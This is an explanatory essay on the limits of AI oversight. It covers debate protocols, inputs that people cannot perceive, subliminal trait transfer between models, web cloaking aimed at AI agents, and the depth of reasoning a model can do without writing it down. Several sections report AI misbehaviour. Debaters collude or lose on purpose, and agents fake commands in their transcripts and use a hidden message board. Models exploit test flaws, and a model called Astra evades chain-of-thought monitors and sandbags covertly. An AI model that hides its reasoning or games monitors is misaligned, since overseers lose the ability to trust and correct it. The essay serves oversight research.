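A program can check a formal proof because the claim has an exact meaning, each step is small enough to check with a fixed rule, and nothing outside the file affects whether the proof is valid. Few agent tasks are like this. A program can check that the repair agent stayed under its £300 limit, but it cannot prove that calling an emergency plumber was reasonable, because "reasonable" has no formal definition and the leak happened in a kitchen, outside the file. A proof could show that the payment was justified if the valve had burst, but somebody would still have to find out whether it had. Software comes closer because developers can sometimes state exactly what a program must do, though the proof covers only the requirements they thought to write down.

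### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting debate, the challenger could always tell which half was wrong. Suppose instead that it knows from a reliable table that the total is false but cannot count the primes in any smaller range. It then has to guess which half is wrong each round. If there is only one error, the chance of guessing right in all twenty rounds is about one in a million. A wrong guess in any round leads the debate to a number where the claimant is telling the truth, and the judge sides with the claimant.

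Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty in debates between people, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find, and doesn't need to know where the error is. It may not be possible to write out the whole argument in steps that people can check, because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, that version can be far too long for even the AI to produce.

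In reply, researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025. The challenger assigns each step a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one, and the claimant must then show where those probabilities are wrong. A claimant who doesn't know where the flaw is will struggle to do this. The guarantee requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities would not overturn it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the protocol as progress on the problem. The result is still theoretical, and it doesn't cover arguments that depend on one delicate step.

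### Debaters who miss the same thing, or want the same thing

The two debaters are often copies of the same model. If both make the same mistake, neither will correct it, and the overseer will be no better informed than with a single system, and perhaps more confident. Using models from different developers should help where their mistakes differ, but models trained on much the same text may share many mistakes.

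Debaters with a common interest are harder to deal with. The scoring makes them rivals, but this restrains only systems that care mainly about winning. A system with other aims might lose a debate on purpose. Irving and colleagues also consider a system that breaks into the debate software so that both sides win forever. Keeping debaters apart is not a complete answer, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident found a shared message board when they should have had no contact. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. A debater that found a lie would still have to convince a judge who cannot read activations.

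A debate can also affect what the judge believes about matters other than the question being decided. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce the right answer, with accurate statements at each step, without constraining what else the transcript conveys. For example, a debater might prove that the boiler is leaking while choosing facts that lead the manager to distrust a good plumber.

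### Facts that no judge can check

Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if the coin is never revealed. Khan and colleagues similarly note that, without verified quotations from their stories, the dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. An honest debater could face the same problem in the SmartVault. It might know that the diamond is gone, but if it can only show the faked footage, the judge can't verify its claim.

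One reply is that a debater can suggest collecting new evidence, for example by asking someone to weigh the stone or test its hardness. This works if the test is practical, the other system cannot tamper with it, and the result arrives before the damage is done. When no such test exists, Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward a debater who shows that the question cannot be settled. An overseer who learns this can at least refuse permission.

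Other judgments depend on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose the repair agent pays one firm slightly too much on each of 500 jobs. No single invoice proves anything, but because the overpayments add up, a critic can state the total and defend it, much as the claimant defends a count of primes. It is harder to see how a debater would narrow down the question of why the agent prefers that firm.

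### When a part is enough

Seeing a small part of the evidence can be enough for a judge if these conditions all hold. The record must be complete, and the judge must be able to call up any part of it and trust that nobody has altered it. It must be possible to narrow the disagreement to a small point, immediately or in steps. Someone must be able to find the decisive part of the record and have a reason to reveal it, and the judge must be able to assess that part correctly.

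The repair agent meets these conditions for some questions. If it paid for an emergency plumber to fix a drip, a critic could show the property manager the photo, and the manager would not have to read anything else in the file. But if the two agents had agreed on the price by exchanging pieces of KV cache, the manager would learn nothing even if the critic pointed to the exact numbers that contained the deal.

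Debate therefore reduces how much an overseer has to read, but the debaters may dispute any part of the record, and the overseer needs some way to understand the part they dispute. This requirement is closer to strength (b), translation on demand, than to (c), where everything stays legible from the start. The debaters can also disagree about the translation, so the judge needs a way to test it that doesn't depend on either of them.

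## What do AI systems take in that people cannot perceive?

A debate helps a judge only if the judge can understand the evidence once someone points to it. Some AI inputs, such as the radio echoes that a car's radar measures, fail this test because human senses can't detect them. People can see the whole of other inputs, such as an X-ray, and still miss a pattern that a model uses. AI systems also receive content that people could read but aren't shown, such as web page text that never appears on the user's screen. Displaying the hidden text would let people read it, but a sharper display of the X-ray wouldn't help someone who can't see the pattern.

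### Signals outside human senses

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes. An echo from a lorry 150 metres ahead returns after a millionth of a second, and a slight shift in its frequency gives the lorry's speed towards or away from the radar. Radar works in darkness and fog. Lidar does much the same with pulses of laser light, usually infrared. It produces a point cloud, a long list of the positions from which light bounced back.

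People see colour through three kinds of receptor, so the eye reduces the light from any spot to three signals. A hyperspectral camera may measure 200 narrow bands for the same spot, many of them infrared, and software can use these measurements to identify minerals or diseased crops. Wi-Fi sensing uses radio signals already in the room. Someone who walks between a router and a laptop changes the signal the laptop receives, and a model trained on such changes can estimate whether a person is there and how they are moving, sometimes through a wall.

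People have long used instruments to detect what they can't sense. A ship's officer, for example, looks at the radar screen and then decides what to do. In an AI system, however, the measurements usually go straight to the model, and any picture for the overseer is a by-product.

### What a picture of the data leaves out

Engineers can make sensor data visible in several ways. False-colour images show invisible wavelengths as visible colours. A map shows lidar points or radar echoes from above, often with a box around anything the software classifies as a single object. A summary might read "pedestrian, 40 metres, crossing". The box and the summary show the software's interpretation of the data, so an overseer who relies on them does not see what the sensors measured.

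Suppose a drone with a 200-band camera flies over two fields, and the software decides to water only one of them. The overseer has a common false-colour picture, which uses three of the bands. Drier leaves reflect more short-wave infrared. The invented figures below give the share of light that each field reflects.

| Band | Colour in the picture | Well-watered field | Dry field |
|---|---|---|---|
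| Green (550 nanometres) | Blue | 10% | 10% |
| Red (670 nanometres) | Green | 5% | 5% |
| Near infrared (800 nanometres) | Red | 45% | 45% |
| Short-wave infrared (1,600 nanometres) | Not shown | 20% | 30% |

Both fields appear the same bright red. Only the model had the fourth row, so the same-observation argument applies to the overseer even though the raw data differ.

The overseer could ask for a picture made from other bands, but there are 1,313,400 ways to choose three of the 200 bands. A graph of all 200 readings for each field would show the difference immediately if the overseer knew which two fields to compare. Renderings work best for people who already know what to look for, and others may need another tool to find out which bands influenced the model.

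### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believed was impossible. The researchers measured performance with AUC, the ranking score used in the measurement-tampering experiments, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, and they kept working on data from other hospitals.

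The team then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels alone reached at most 0.61. Breast density and age together reached 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Denser bone might have revealed a patient's race, but when the researchers removed the bone density information, the AUC for identifying Black patients was still about 0.95. The models could still predict race from images filtered until a person could make out no anatomy. In most cases, they predicted race almost as well from one ninth of an image as from the whole.

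The comparison with doctors is a little unfair. *RadDiff* (2026) points out that clinicians never train to infer race from X-rays, whereas the models learned from thousands of labelled examples. With practice, people might learn to perceive some of what now seems imperceptible.

Later research has found several partial explanations. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. A review by Sutariya and Petersen (2026), *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, reports that counts of the grey levels were enough to identify race. It also lists the patient's position relative to the X-ray beam as a major contributor, and *RadDiff* attributes most of the effect to such non-biological factors. In heart ultrasound,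 *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex well, but predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to other institutions.

Visible cues may also contribute. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) linked predictions of Black race to more conspicuous bones and to lower collarbones, although its expert panel had expected the opposite for collarbones. None of this fully explains the original result, since Gichoya and colleagues got similar performance from models trained on images from one hospital or one type of equipment.

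### Whether the models use what they can detect

A model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 disease models on one collection of chest X-rays and measured how well they could recover age, sex and race from each model's internal features. Models that encoded these characteristics more strongly tended to have more unequal error rates between groups. The correlation was 0.82 for age in recognising healthy patients and 0.71 for race in detecting fluid around the lungs. This is evidence that models use these characteristics as shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that any particular diagnosis relied on one.

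Training methods meant to remove the shortcuts largely closed the gaps on the original data, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the models that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere.

Sutariya and Petersen are more optimistic. They cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, which lowered the AUC for predicting race on another hospital's images from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected diagnosis (0.742 against 0.738). Cropping made no difference to race prediction on images from the original hospital. They also cite evidence that disease models encode about as much racial information as a model trained on everyday photographs, which would suggest that the disease models make little or no use of it.

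*Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the Gichoya study, warns that if a model secretly used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the data the model had. A complete copy of the input would therefore not help an overseer detect the problem. But an auditor who cannot see the pattern in the pixels could still use other records, such as each patient's race and eventual diagnosis, to compare error rates between groups, as Yang and colleagues did.

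Comparing error rates across groups works only for characteristics that somebody thought to record. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2025), models predicted whether patients had public or private insurance from X-rays that doctors had labelled normal, with an AUC of about 0.70. Predictions from age, race and sex together reached only 0.59. An auditor who compared error rates by age, race and sex alone might therefore miss errors that vary with insurance type. The problem extends beyond images. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

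### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

A change to a photograph of a dog can be too small for a person to notice and still make an image classifier label it "cat". Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that they often exploit real patterns that people don't see but that help the classifier with ordinary photographs. Many researchers had treated adversarial examples as a flaw in the classifier.

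In their definitions, a feature *f* turns an image *x* into a number, such as how furry the image looks. With two classes, the label *y* is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging change δ from a set of permitted small changes:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second condition.

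To test whether such features help, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They altered each image very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a new class chosen at random, then labelled it with that class. To a person, most of the training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. A new model trained on it scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

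In another version, every class had a fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for all the dogs. A model that relied on what people can see would have learned to call dogs cats and failed the test, but the new model still scored 43.7%. On larger photographs, models scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

Other researchers dispute how far the explanation extends. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in a particular model and involve no useful feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones. If they are, models should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Neither objection overturns the original result, in which models learned to classify real photographs by training on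 images whose labels contradicted everything people could see in them.

### The cost of ignoring fragile features

Developers can use adversarial training to make a model rely less on non-robust features. They alter each training image, within set limits, to mislead the model as much as possible, and train it to give the right answer anyway. A theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why this can reduce accuracy. For some kinds of data, many weak clues together give high accuracy, but any robust classifier has to ignore them.

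Suppose one sturdy clue, worth +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also 900 faint, independent clues. Each averages 0.1 in the direction of the right label, with a standard deviation of 1, so any one of them is right only 54% of the time. Their average is much steadier:

0.1 / (1/√900) = 3 standard deviations from zero.

A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift every clue by up to 0.2, they can move the average from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the same classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attacker could also shift the faint clues' average to zero, leaving them with no information, so no classifier can guarantee more than the sturdy clue's 95% accuracy under attack. In this example, making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy on unattacked data by about five percentage points.

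*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy 186 models lost through adversarial training. The fairest comparison is with the published accuracy of the same model design after ordinary training, which was available for about half of the models.

| Image test | Average accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy under attack | Points below the same design with ordinary training | Points below the best ordinary model |
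|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on change to each pixel | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

It is unclear how much of this loss is unavoidable. The theorem covers some kinds of data, and nobody has shown that photographs are among them. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but only robust training finds it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists many attempts to reduce the trade-off, including using extra unlabelled data, and *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports gains on both altered and unaltered images. However, of the models Bunzel could match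 to an ordinary counterpart, only two did better than their counterparts on unaltered images, each by about 0.4 points.

People recognise everyday objects well and aren't fooled by such tiny changes, so features that survive those changes must be enough for that kind of task. We don't have that evidence for tasks that people can't do at all.

People may not be able to perceive a robust feature, either. In Gichoya's study, models still predicted race with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80 from noisy X-rays and 0.64 to 0.72 from blurred ones. Adversarial training could therefore leave that signal in place, and the table gives only a rough idea of how much performance models would lose if they were limited to visible features.

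### Number lists that pass on a preference

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. They told one copy, the teacher, that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the requested format. They then trained a fresh copy, the student, on 25,800 of these lists without the instruction about cats, and asked it many times to name its favourite animal.

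When training could change all the student's weights, it answered "cat" 3% of the time. When training could change only a very small add-on to the weights, it answered "cat" 87% of the time. The add-on uses a common method called LoRA, which leaves each of the model's large weight matrices W fixed and learns a much simpler correction:

W′ = W + BA.

B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. Feng and colleagues used rank 1, the simplest possible correction. With 500,000 lists, students acquired the preference strongly even when training could change every weight.

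That last result counts against *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had reported no transfer when all the weights were trained on 10,000 lists. The paper also describes a student that learned a preference for wolves while a standard opening instruction was present. The student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test included the same instruction, but only 12.9% of the time without it, not far above the original model's 8.9%. An overseer who tested only without the instruction could easily have missed the change.

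Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model, the model from which both were made. They explain that, in theory, when two copies start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs also moves its weights toward the other's, whatever the outputs are about. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on small models and compared each student with control students trained on lists from an unbiased teacher.

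| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in the probability of naming the animal, in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for models from the Pythia family, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. So a shared base model makes transfer far stronger but isn't necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found signs of transfer between two variants from one model family but not between different families.

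Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random ones drawn at the teacher's frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. After this change, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. An overseer could look for unusual frequencies by comparing the lists with those of an unbiased copy, but would still have no way to tell that a surplus of some numbers came from a preference for cats.

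Checking the lists alone also can't show whether they are safe, because the same lists had little effect under one training method and a large effect under another. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that audits of AI-generated data consider how developers will use it. Developers can also record which model produced the data, avoid training closely related models on it, and compare the student model's behaviour before and after training. Most of the experiments so far involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so it isn't clear how readily more complicated or dangerous traits would transfer.

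### Content that only the machine receives

A document or web page can contain text that a program reads but a human reader never sees. A website can also detect a visiting AI agent and send it a different page from the one a person would get at the same address. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) calls this agent-targeted cloaking and cites 2026 reports of advertising copy, a defamatory biography and decoy pages that websites served only to AI systems. The user usually sees only the agent's answer and has no reason to suspect that the page was different.

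For example, the repair agent might recommend a plumber because the firm's website gave it glowing reviews. If the property manager later opens the same address and finds no reviews, the recommendation looks made up. To settle the matter, the company needs a copy of exactly what the agent received, not just the page's address. This is strength (a), a complete record. The manager can then compare the reviews in that copy with the public page.

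Someone still has to compare the page a website serves to an AI agent with the page it serves to a person. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* reports that existing surveys of how websites treat AI systems test one kind of user at a time. They can establish whether a site admits an agent, but not whether the agent gets the same page as a person. A difference isn't proof of deception, since many sites vary their pages by country or time of day, but overseers can use it to decide where to look.

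### Checking a vehicle with superhuman sensors

An overseer can investigate a vehicle's decisions without being able to perceive its radar or lidar data. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board established from the car's records that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. The investigators needed the system's successive conclusions and their timing, which they could read in the records.

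If a delivery van brakes hard at night on a road that looks empty in its camera footage, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data through the same software to see whether the software brakes again. This requires the raw data, and a lidar that records a million points a second at 16 bytes each produces about 58 gigabytes an hour, so an operator may be tempted to keep only the software's outputs. If the engineers test a changed version of the software that doesn't brake, the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have recorded as the van drove on, so they need a simulator from that point.

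They can also run the replay again without the radar data. If the van no longer brakes, the decision depended on the radar. If it still brakes, the radar may still have mattered, because the lidar might have been enough without it. Chen and colleagues had this problem when they blanked out each ninth of the X-rays in turn. Whichever part was missing, the model's AUC stayed between 0.651 and 0.667, close to the 0.668 it reached with whole images. Yet any ninth on its own gave an AUC between 0.59 and 0.64. To find similar overlaps between the van's sensors, engineers would have to remove the data from several sensors at once. The software might also behave oddly just because it was never trained with a sensor missing.

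An independent sensor can check a reading directly. If the radar indicates a pedestrian, a thermal camera that the driving software cannot access should show a warm body in the same place. The overseer doesn't have to see radio waves to notice that the two readings conflict. Matching readings are weaker evidence than conflicting ones, since heavy rain might cause errors in both sensors.

Finally, the overseer can count outcomes, such as collisions and unnecessary stops, over many journeys. This requires no access to the sensors at all, but it is slow to reveal rare failures. If *p* is the chance of a serious crash on each trip, then the chance of *N* trips without one is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives

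p ≈ 3/N.

After a million trips without a serious crash, the overseer can be 95% confident only that the serious crash rate is below about three per million trips. This limit applies only to the software and roads in those trips, so a major update would mean starting the count again.

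## What happens when a model reasons without writing it down?

The investigators in Tempe could follow the Uber car's conclusions because its software had logged them. A language model leaves a comparable log only when it writes out its reasoning as a chain of thought. It does this partly because current models can't finish long problems any other way. Much of the hope that people can oversee these models depends on that limitation.

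### Why hard problems need written steps

Within one run through a model's layers, information cannot travel from a high layer back to a low one. If a result emerges only near the top, few layers remain to use it. The model can get around this limit by writing the result as a token, which enters at the bottom on the next run.

Some long calculations need few steps in a row. A model can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding 512 pairs at once, then 256 pairs of the results, and so on. In other problems, each step needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a shortcut. If each layer could do only one such step, an 80-layer model would have to write down at least two intermediate results to complete 200 steps.

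Korbak and colleagues built their 2025 position paper on this fact. They argue that a model must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can by default understand what it writes there. The architecture explains only why the model has to write. People can usually read the result because models learn language from human text and mostly keep using words in their ordinary senses. If the most dangerous behaviour requires long planning, some of that planning should appear in text that a monitor can read.

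The paper distinguishes this necessity from a tendency to think out loud. Models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to, and they have written things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. Such remarks are useful to a monitor, but a model that doesn't need to write them might stop. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the success of chain-of-thought monitoring so far depends on necessity and how much on this tendency.

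### Measuring the longest unwritten stretch

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned the argument into a number. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. Since many circuits can compute the same function *f*, they take the shallowest one of reasonable size:

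depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C).

Opaque serial depth counts only the stretches between points that people can read. Every readable token ends one stretch and starts another.

Their worked example is a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and outputs one number.

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. All four units work at once, so this takes 2 steps.
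- Each unit in the second layer multiplies four incoming numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with zero (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but skips the last operation, which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations in all. Suppose the network runs ten times, with each output becoming the next input. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if people can read the number that passes between runs, but it rises to as much as 90 if they can't.

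For real models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard model with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17).

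The brackets mean rounding up. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, so for a text of 8,192 tokens the formula gives 80 × (52 + 13 + 17) = 6,560. Lengthening the text to a million tokens raises the figure by less than a tenth, whereas doubling the layers doubles it. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown slowly in recent years. Developers got their large gains in reasoning by letting models write more.

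A shallow model will probably struggle with some tasks unless it writes out its reasoning. For instance, if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, no shallow circuit can solve certain planning problems. But depth only limits how many consecutive steps a model can take, and two models of equal depth can differ greatly in what they achieve within that limit.

The number also depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material, if developers have added no new symbols or vectors to the output, and if they haven't repurposed the words to encode something else. This definition lets developers calculate the depth before training starts, but a chain of thought that training has turned into gibberish still counts as readable.

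A diffusion model drafts a block of text all at once and revises it over several rounds, so its depth can depend heavily on whether people can read the intermediate drafts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the depth of Google's DiffusionGemma at 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can read the drafts. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times as great in the worst case, or about a third of that with the number of rounds the model typically uses.

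### Two ways round the bottleneck

Writing out its reasoning is a slow way for a model to carry information from one step to the next, because a token holds far less information than a hidden state. The model also has to pick one word even when several lines of reasoning look promising. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let models reason without writing out the steps.

In 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a simple form of latent reasoning. The model's final hidden state is fed back in as the next input instead of being converted to a token. This repeats for as many steps as the designer allows, and then the model returns to writing words.

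The other method is recurrent depth, or looping. The model runs the same stack of layers several times before it produces each token, so its hidden states might pass through 80 layers three times instead of once. Looping appeals to companies because it gets better performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

The two differ greatly in how far a model can reason without producing anything readable. The figures below come from applying the rules of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and of Sheffield and colleagues to the Llama example.

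| Design | Longest stretch without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, however long its chain of thought | 6,560 steps |
| Same layers looped three times per token | About 19,700 |
| 1,000 Coconut-style steps in a row | About 6.6 million |
| Unreadable memory that the model reads and rewrites across tasks | No fixed limit |

A looped model still has to write a token after its last loop, so running a few loops is like adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a 60-layer stack run twice could be about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. But a developer can raise the number of loops later, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even a doubling is equivalent to years of growth in ordinary models. They are more worried about newer designs such as the "full-bandwidth transformer" of 2026, which carries an unreadable state from token to token through the whole text.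 Such a model can write ordinary sentences while following a second, unwritten line of reasoning.

### The Astra episode

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The report cited an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. According to the report, the technique improved Astra's performance but meant the model would reveal less of its reasoning. That might not be a significant problem in Astra itself, but it had raised concerns inside OpenAI about what would happen if developers pushed the technique further.

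Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of expletives. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read. Kokotajlo's organisation had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading company adopts neuralese in March 2027.

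Greenblatt's full argument was more measured than that sentence. The article suggested that the amount of opaque reasoning was limited, so Astra would still depend on written reasoning to some extent. Greenblatt mainly feared that OpenAI or a competitor would next scale up the loop until the model reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. The Hugging Face investigators had relied heavily on the chains of thought to reconstruct what the agents did. Some of those agents had faked commands in their transcripts, and Greenblatt argued that agents able to plan at length without writing could have built an elaborate false story and left little sign of it.

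About four hours after the article appeared, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he did not want confused reporting to set off "a race into unmonitorability". He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him to Pachocki's post.

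Many critics were relieved. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to set up an industry standard. Another researcher, who posts as xuan, had already argued that people were overreacting because a loop does much the same as a few extra layers. Xuan would worry more if Astra ran something like 100 passes before each token, which Pachocki's figure rules out.

Still, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the relevant comparison is with the models Astra replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think these were plausibly as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If they had two thirds of GPT-4's depth and Astra has twice GPT-4's depth, Astra is three times as deep as its predecessors. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published the architecture or a figure for its depth.

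Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki also co-authored the 2025 position paper. The position paper lists recurrent depth among the designs that could weaken monitoring. It acknowledges that a developer might go ahead with an architecture whose chain of thought can't be monitored, but suggests documenting that decision when the model is released.

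### What OpenAI's own tests showed

OpenAI published its test results in Astra's system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a long commentary, quotes the card extensively. The tests compared monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both.

When nobody gave Astra a reason to hide anything, its chains of thought contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models, largely because they were shorter. When it reasoned at greater length, a monitor could still learn enough to detect misbehaviour. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it shortened that reasoning more on tasks that involved misbehaviour than on other tasks, and it sometimes evaded monitors that saw only the chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions still worked reliably.

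OpenAI also asked Astra to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, without the monitor noticing. Astra could do this well enough that OpenAI concluded it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. A sandbagging model gives a wrong answer but takes no unusual action, so a monitor that watches actions has little evidence of sandbagging.

Other results support the 2025 argument. OpenAI gave Astra hidden mathematics problems to solve alongside its main task. Astra solved them, but a monitor that knew to look for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra can't conceal the working for a hard problem inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that the danger may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

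*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that inference. Someone plotting a revolution can keep train times and the price of eggs in a notebook that the secret police read, as long as the plot isn't in it. Similarly, an agent that arranges repairs could compare quotes and check dates in its chain of thought while steering work to a favoured firm for a reason it never writes down. The model only needs to be able to do the incriminating part of its reasoning unwritten, and that part may be short.

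People also disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's researchers attribute this to a jump in the model's general ability, not to its architecture or to training that directly rewarded or penalised the chain of thought. The commentary argues that the drop in monitorability is too large to fit the existing trend and that something else probably changed. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause but doesn't prove it. The outlook is worse if OpenAI is right, because a company can remove a loop from its next model but won't choose to make that model less able.

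### How much models can do without writing

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured this ability in 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. They used 43 sets of questions, on subjects from mathematics to tool use, and prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each question they estimated *t*, the time a person would need, and then fitted a curve:

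chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(b · (log t − log h))).

*b* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon. For GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Time horizons had doubled roughly every 373 days, though the data were compatible with anything from 167 to 691 days.

The minutes measure how hard a question is for a person, and the model may answer it in a second. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of reasoning could be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to plan a long deception. If their trend continues, models would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

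In December 2026, UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), along with a technical report on its tests of new models. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. No model tested earlier had got beyond problems rated at about 6 minutes. If that limit had doubled every 373 days, reaching 40 minutes would have taken nearly three years, but Astra got there sooner.

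The 40-minute estimate comes from mathematics alone, so it can't be placed directly on the curve from Ward and colleagues, which covers many subjects. UK AISI had also warned in Astra's system card that the model might have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate such an estimate. OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, so other researchers can't repeat the test with new problems.

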